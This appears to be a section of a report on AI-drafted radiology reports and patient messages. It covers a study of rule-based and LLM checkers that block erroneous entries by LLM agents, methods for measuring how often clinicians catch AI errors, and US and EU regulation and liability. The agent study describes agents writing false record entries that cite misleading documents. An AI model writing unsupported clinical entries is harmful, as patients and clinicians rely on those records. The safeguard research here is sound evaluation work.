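Software can also check an AI draft before a clinician reads it. Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, compared such checks using six LLM agents, which can open documents and make entries in a record themselves. The agents recorded who had been told about a finding, prepared notes for cancer meetings and updated the status of follow-up scans in 48 invented cases. Most cases had two versions, one of which contained a misleading document.

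| Checks on each entry | Attempts with a high-severity error |
|---|---|
| Basic permissions only | 19.4% |
| Fixed rules added | 16.7% |
| Fixed rules and an LLM checker added | 13.2% |

The rules checked facts such as whether a cited report existed, was current and belonged to the right examination. In one case, a CT scan showed an unexpected pulmonary embolism, and nobody had told the referring doctor. The agent's summary listed a finding from the previous day's X-ray as already communicated, which could have made it look as if someone had discussed the CT. A rule blocked the entry because the X-ray report belonged to another examination, and the agent removed the statement.

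The LLM checker looked for problems that are hard to define with rules, such as a "possible" diagnosis that had become definite. With both layers in place, about two thirds of the blocked entries were correct (404 of 595). This did little harm because the agents revised the entries themselves, but sending the same false alarms to a radiologist would be a serious nuisance.

Even with both layers, 17.4% of attempts with a misleading document ended in a high-severity error. The agents had usually opened the document, and 58% of the false statements they wrote in these cases cited it. If a transfer letter puts a pneumothorax on the wrong side, an entry that repeats the mistake still cites a real source about the right patient. Using a larger model as the checker for two of the agents didn't reduce errors further.

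Eminovic and colleagues conclude that human reviewers should concentrate on what the safeguards can't verify. A screen could show that software has confirmed a statement's patient, date and source, and leave the radiologist to judge whether the statement is true. Researchers need to test whether radiologists would then check the rest more carefully, or less carefully because the draft had already passed a check.

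### Measuring the catch rate

Whatever design a hospital chooses, it has to measure whether its clinicians catch the errors. A workable procedure has five steps.

1. Keep every raw draft, along with the model's version, the information the model received and the final text.
2. Compare each draft with its final text, and separate corrections of clinical errors from changes of style. An LLM can do the first sorting, though the lower agreement on technical terms at NYU suggests that a person should check a sample.
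3. Take random samples of drafts that clinicians approved unedited and drafts that they edited. Ask reviewers who don't know which are which to check the raw drafts against the source, then see which errors survived in the final texts.
4. Plant known errors where they can't reach a patient, for example in drafts for past cases.
5. Estimate the catch rate for each type of error, with its margin of uncertainty.

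Radiology sources already support parts of this procedure. *Narrow vs Generative AI*, slides by Keith Dreyer of the American College of Radiology on the FDA's website, includes monitoring the differences between draft and final report. In an interview for *Emerging Insights on Generative AI in Radiology, Clinical Governance and Post-Deployment Monitoring* (Hall, 2026), Nina Kottler, the chief medical AI officer of Mosaic Clinical Technologies, described a way to keep the work manageable. LLMs compare the AI's output with all the reports, and radiologists then review a subset of the cases where the two agree as well as those where they differ. Reviewing the agreements is essential because an error that the radiologist accepted looks like agreement. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* advises departments to put one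 person in charge of monitoring and to update the clinical director regularly.

Suppose a hospital's radiologists sign 10,000 chest X-ray reports from AI drafts in a month, 6,000 of them unedited and 4,000 edited. Reviewers check the drafts for 400 of the unedited reports (1 in 15) and 200 of the edited ones (1 in 20). They find 22 clinically significant errors. Eight are in unedited reports, so the radiologists missed them all. Of the 14 in edited reports, the radiologists corrected 11 and missed three. Scaled up to the whole month, this gives

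errors corrected = 11 × 20 = 220

errors missed = (8 × 15) + (3 × 20) = 180

catch rate = 220 ÷ (220 + 180) = 55%

The table divides the same errors by type. The last column gives approximate 95% ranges.

| Type of error | Found in sample | Estimated corrected | Estimated missed | Catch rate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 10 | 40 | 130 | 24% | 6% to 59% |
| Wrong or invented statement | 12 | 180 | 50 | 78% | 49% to 93% |
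| All | 22 | 220 | 180 | 55% | 35% to 74% |

After reviewing 600 X-rays, the department still would not know whether its catch rate was above or below the 61% that radiologists would have needed with MAIRA-X's drafts. Reviewing four times as many would narrow the overall range to about 45% to 65%. The catch rates by error type are even less certain, but the department can already use them to choose what to try. If most of the errors it misses are omissions, evidence links would do little, and it would do better to have radiologists search the image before the draft appears.

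The true catch rate is probably lower than 55%, because reviewers also miss errors. The comparison in step 2 reveals the errors that radiologists corrected, but an error that both the radiologist and the reviewer overlook is not counted. If the reviewers find only 70% of the errors left in the final texts, the radiologists missed about 257 errors and the catch rate is 46%. Having several reviewers check each X-ray would help, since only one of three Mayo reviewers noticed most of the errors in MAIRA-X's drafts.

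Planted errors avoid this problem because the hospital knows where they are. If radiologists catch 60 of 100, their true catch rate is plausibly between about 50% and 69%, a much narrower range than the one from 600 reviewed X-rays. Twenty radiologists would need to see only five errors each, though the results would be enough to judge only the department, not any individual. The planted errors have to resemble the model's real ones, and people may be more alert if they suspect a test. Planting errors in live drafts would be more realistic, but it would require software that reliably blocks those reports before anyone acts on them, and a single failure could harm a patient.

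Counting edits would take much less work, but it can't replace any of this. In the example, radiologists edited 4,000 reports (40%), but corrected a significant error in at most 220 of them. Suppose the hospital then adapts the drafts to each radiologist's style, and the number of edited reports falls to 2,000 (20%). If only stylistic edits have disappeared, the radiologists still correct 220 errors and miss 180. But the count could also be 2,000 if they had started to check less carefully too, and now corrected only 110 errors and missed 290.

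## What do regulators and courts expect of the clinician who signs?

Under American and European law, a clinician's check can affect, depending on the rule, whether software counts as a medical device, whether a patient must be told about AI, and who pays when an error causes harm. The rules give little detail on how thorough the check must be, and none sets a minimum share of errors the clinician must catch.

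### Software that reads the image

In the United States, software that drafts a report from a scan is a medical device, however carefully a radiologist checks the draft. Guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), sets out when software that advises clinicians falls outside device regulation. It has to meet four conditions:

1. It doesn't analyse a medical image or a signal such as a heart tracing.
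2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results or a finished radiology report.
3. It gives recommendations to a clinician, without replacing the clinician's judgement.
4. It lets the clinician independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

A model that drafts from the image fails the first condition, and a careful check under the fourth can't make up for that.

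Under the guidance, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules for software that turns a radiologist's own findings into a proposed summary with a diagnosis, provided that a clinician reviews, revises and finalizes the text. If the software also analyses the image to produce the findings, the rules apply in full. Although a radiologist signs both kinds of draft, the distinction is sensible, because the radiologist can check a summary against the findings they have just dictated, but nothing in the text would reveal a tumour that the software missed.

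The FDA had authorized more than 1,500 devices with AI by late summer 2026, but none that used generative AI, a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) points to an apparent exception, an UpDoc tool that the agency cleared in December 2025. An LLM handles the tool's conversation, but a fixed protocol works underneath it, which may be why the spokesperson didn't count it. Neither this tool nor a DeepHealth chest X-ray product cleared in September 2026 drafts radiology reports. DeepHealth built its product on a foundation model, a large model that can serve many purposes, but Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) describes software that detects and locates suspected abnormalities.

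### What "breakthrough" means

At least three companies have an FDA breakthrough designation for software that drafts reports. Cognita received one in March 2026, and Aidoc announced one for First Read in June (Palmer, 2026, *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods*). Harrison.ai followed in late November.

The FDA's Breakthrough Device designation gives a company more regular contact with the agency, priority in the review queue and, where appropriate, a more flexible trial design. It does not allow the company to sell the product or establish that the product works. *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), the company's own announcement, reports that only 16% of breakthrough devices have received marketing authorization, although two of Harrison.ai's four have. The 16% understates a new device's chances because it includes recent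 designations whose makers haven't finished testing.

Harrison.ai's software drafts reports from the current image, earlier images and reports, and the patient's history. In a pilot study, its drafts cut reporting time by 49%. In a separate internal test, they contained on average 63% of the abnormalities that an unaided radiologist had missed. The 63% figure is promising, but it describes the drafts, not the signed reports. A radiologist still has to accept a finding they didn't see themselves, and the announcement doesn't include how often radiologists caught errors in the drafts.

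First Read's designation covers only four life-threatening findings on chest X-rays. The product remains investigational, so Aidoc can't sell it, but hospitals can use it in research that an ethics board has approved, so patients may already have reports that began as First Read drafts. The lower discrepancy rates Aidoc published in November don't change the product's legal status.

Authorizing such software is difficult because the FDA usually judges imaging AI one finding at a time, and a draft could mention thousands. "We can't do every one," Cognita's chief executive told Palmer. In August 2026, the agency published a discussion paper describing another approach. It would rate each product on how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. It would then test the product's general competence, much as medical boards examine doctors, and keep monitoring it in use. One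 option is for independent clinicians to review samples of real outputs. Hospitals would need similar samples to measure their catch rates.

The paper is only a request for comments. FDA's introductory page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, says the paper proposes no change of policy.

The FDA has declined to assume that users will notice when imaging AI goes wrong. Carey, in *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*, describes a petition on behalf of Harrison.ai that asked the agency to let companies with an existing clearance add new capabilities without a new application, if they studied the results after launch. In April 2026, AuntMinnie reported that the agency had rejected the arguments for such an exemption, along with a broad statement about users' ability to detect performance problems. The sepsis model's unnoticed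 failures show that the agency had good reason to be sceptical.

Who needs authorization is less clear when a company sells an unfinished model and the hospital completes the training on its own scans. In August 2026, Mosaic Clinical Technologies asked the FDA to settle this question. AuntMinnie's *Radiology Partners unit Mosaic petitions FDA on imaging AI regulation* reports Mosaic's position that a model designed and marketed for diagnostic imaging is a device even if the customer adjusts it afterwards. Mosaic has a commercial interest in that answer, since its parent company owns Cognita, which is going through the FDA's process and would otherwise compete with companies that avoid it. The argument is still strong, because a final round of training by a hospital does not replace evidence that the model is safe.

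### Software that answers patients

Tools that draft replies to patients usually work from text, so they can meet the first condition. The FDA's guidance has no example of such a tool. The closest example is software that gathers possible care instructions to help a clinician assemble discharge papers. The agency doesn't consider this software a device if the clinician can review the basis for the instructions.

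The clinician's check matters much more for patient messages than in radiology, because the FDA treats software that gives medical recommendations directly to patients as a device. A drafted reply goes to a clinician before it goes to the patient. If a hospital let the software send clinical advice by itself, the hospital could hardly argue that the tool was only advising clinicians.

Some tools may fail the fourth condition even when a clinician checks the draft. If a draft recommends a treatment without showing which guideline or part of the chart it relied on, the clinician has little basis for reviewing the recommendation. The FDA also says that software for urgent decisions can't meet this condition, because clinicians are unlikely to have time to review its reasoning. Hospitals don't intend message tools for emergencies, but patients may still write about them, as in two of Biro's simulated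 messages.

Drafts about appointments don't raise these problems. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer, told MedTech Dive that "no one really wants to be the guinea pig", so many companies were staying with administrative tools until the FDA clarified its requirements.

### When a California patient gets a notice

California's law AB 3030, in force since January 1, 2025, applies when a clinic or hospital uses generative AI to write to patients about their health. Unless a clinician has checked the message, it must include a notice that AI generated it and instructions for reaching a human. Messages about scheduling or billing need neither.

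California's law exempts any message that a licensed or certified provider has "read and reviewed" from its disclaimer requirement. Legislators amended the bill to add this exemption, according to an August analysis by the Medical Board of California (2024). The provider must check the message before it goes out, as Morgan Lewis' *California Law Requiring Disclaimers by Healthcare Providers Using GenAI Will Affect Providers* (2024) explains, so a hospital can't qualify by auditing sent messages. A check by someone who is neither licensed nor certified doesn't count either.

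AB 3030 doesn't define "read and reviewed", set a minimum review time or require the provider to open the chart. The physicians in Biro's experiment who sent flawed drafts unedited could have sent them to real patients in California without a notice that AI generated them, as long as they had read them. The exemption wouldn't protect them from a malpractice claim, because it only concerns disclosure.

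The exemption makes the notice more informative than the labels tested at Duke. A patient in California who sees the notice can infer that probably no licensed provider checked the message, which is a good reason to be careful with it. But a message without a notice may seem safer than it is. Carolyn Metnick, a health lawyer, mentions this concern and advises providers not to let the review become a rubber stamp. UC San Diego's physicians review the drafts, so its label goes further than the law requires.

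Texas Senate Bill 1188, in force since September 2025, requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to review the records it creates and to tell patients about the AI. Because practitioners must tell patients even when they have reviewed the records, the state doesn't have to define an adequate review to decide when notice is required. But patients can't tell from the notice whether a practitioner has checked the text.

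### Europe's duty of oversight

The European Union's AI Act classes AI as high-risk if it is part of a medical device that needs approval from an outside body, which covers most software that interprets scans. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on it too much, which the Act calls automation bias. Article 26 requires hospitals to assign this oversight to people with the necessary training, competence, authority and support.

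These duties do not apply to medical devices yet. The Act originally set their start date at August 2, 2027, but a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus moves it to August 2, 2028.

Article 14 is more demanding than California's exemption because it covers the system's design as well as the act of reading. A reporting tool that made it hard to reject a draft would probably violate it. But awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard, since wrong suggestions misled even the physicians trained in AI in the trial that Sánchez describes. A developer could display a warning about automation bias on every screen without helping clinicians catch more errors. Tests with planted errors would be better evidence that oversight is effective, though Article 14 doesn't explicitly require them.

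A tool that only drafts messages may not be a medical device, in which case Article 14 wouldn't normally apply. The Act has an exemption similar to California's. Publishers must disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest unless a human has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility, but this rule doesn't cover private messages to patients.

### How jurors judge a radiologist who overrules AI

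In a malpractice case, the patient usually has to show that the clinician did less than a reasonable colleague would have done, and that this caused harm. An AI draft complicates the first point because it gives the court a second opinion on the same scan.

Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) tested how people react to that second opinion in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*. They asked 1,334 American adults to act as jurors in an invented lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The table shows how many sided with the patient.

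| Use of AI in the case | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56% | 65% |
| AI missed it too | 50% | 64% |
| AI found it, radiologist did not | 73% | 79% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. Agreeing with the AI did not clearly protect the radiologist, but overruling a correct AI made them considerably more likely to lose.

Some jurors also heard that half of the AI's positive findings were false alarms. In the brain bleed case, this reduced the share who sided with the patient from 73% to 49%, but it made little difference in the lung cancer case. A false-alarm rate of one half is realistic and close to the rate calculated above for AI-written X-ray reports. A hospital that knows its model's error rates can therefore give its radiologists a better defence and better information for their work.

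In a follow-up experiment by Bernstein's group, about three quarters of the jurors sided with the patient when the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, with the AI's result, compared with about half when the radiologist had looked first without the AI and then again with it. Forming an opinion before seeing the draft may therefore protect radiologists in court, whether or not it helps them catch more errors.

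These jurors read short summaries on their own, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and argue with one another. The AI in these cases also flagged an abnormality instead of writing a report. Fear of a lawsuit may still influence radiologists, as it did two readers in Kim's aneurysm study. Radiologists checking drafts would then leave doubtful findings in the report, and patients would have more unnecessary scans. Fear of lawsuits also gives hospitals a reason to delete raw drafts, which could become evidence, although they need those drafts to measure the catch rate.

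No reported court decision appears to settle what a radiologist or physician owes a patient when checking an AI draft. In *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2024), Michelle Mello and Neel Guha analysed 51 American court decisions on injuries involving software. Most of the decisions concerned conventional programs rather than AI.

New EU product liability rules will give patients a clearer way to claim against software makers. The rules cover products sold from December 9, 2026, and treat software as a product. A patient harmed by defective software can claim without proving that its maker was negligent, and a clinician's failure to notice the error does not reduce the maker's liability to the patient.

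### Can one person answer for the whole draft?

Critics object that a signature can put blame on someone who could not realistically have checked everything. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how blame for an automated system's failure can fall on a person who had little control over the system, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash.

Suppose a radiologist needs 160 seconds to report each X-ray with an AI draft, about the average at Northwestern. That allows 180 reports in eight hours of uninterrupted work. If the hospital expects 240 because it has bought drafting software, the radiologist must either leave 60 patients waiting or spend only 120 seconds on each report and check every draft less carefully. If they then miss a tumour, only their name is on the report, even though the hospital's target forced the choice.

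Contracts can also shift blame to the clinician who signs. Mosaic's petition says that several developers disclaim responsibility for their models' reliability, leaving "substantial responsibility" with the users, according to RT Medical. A radiologist can reject a bad draft but can't inspect the training data or renegotiate the contract.

The argument for holding the clinician responsible is that somebody has to be able to refuse the draft, and only a person with the image or chart in front of them can do that in time to protect the patient. A developer learns of an error later, if at all. A licensing board can discipline a physician but not a model, and a patient needs someone who can explain the report. A clinician who knew that the developer would pay for every mistake would also have less reason to look for mistakes. The American College of Radiology's *PFCC AI Patient Handout* tells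 patients that radiologists remain responsible for reading images and making decisions.

This reply justifies holding clinicians responsible for errors that a proper check would reveal, but not for every error in the text they sign. A physician who sends a draft that overlooks warning signs in the patient's message could have rejected it. If the draft repeats an outdated dose from the medication list, the fault lies with whoever failed to update the record. A hospital that allows 12 seconds per X-ray should be responsible for missed findings that nobody could see in that time.

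To be able to refuse a draft in practice, a clinician also needs enough time, access to the source and a boss who doesn't treat every rejected draft as lost productivity. Article 26's requirement of authority and support nearly covers these conditions. American malpractice law lets a patient sue the hospital as well as the clinician, but the patient would have to show that the workload or the software contributed to the harm. The hospital's logs would be the best evidence of that, since they record how many drafts the clinician had to check that day and how long each one stayed open.
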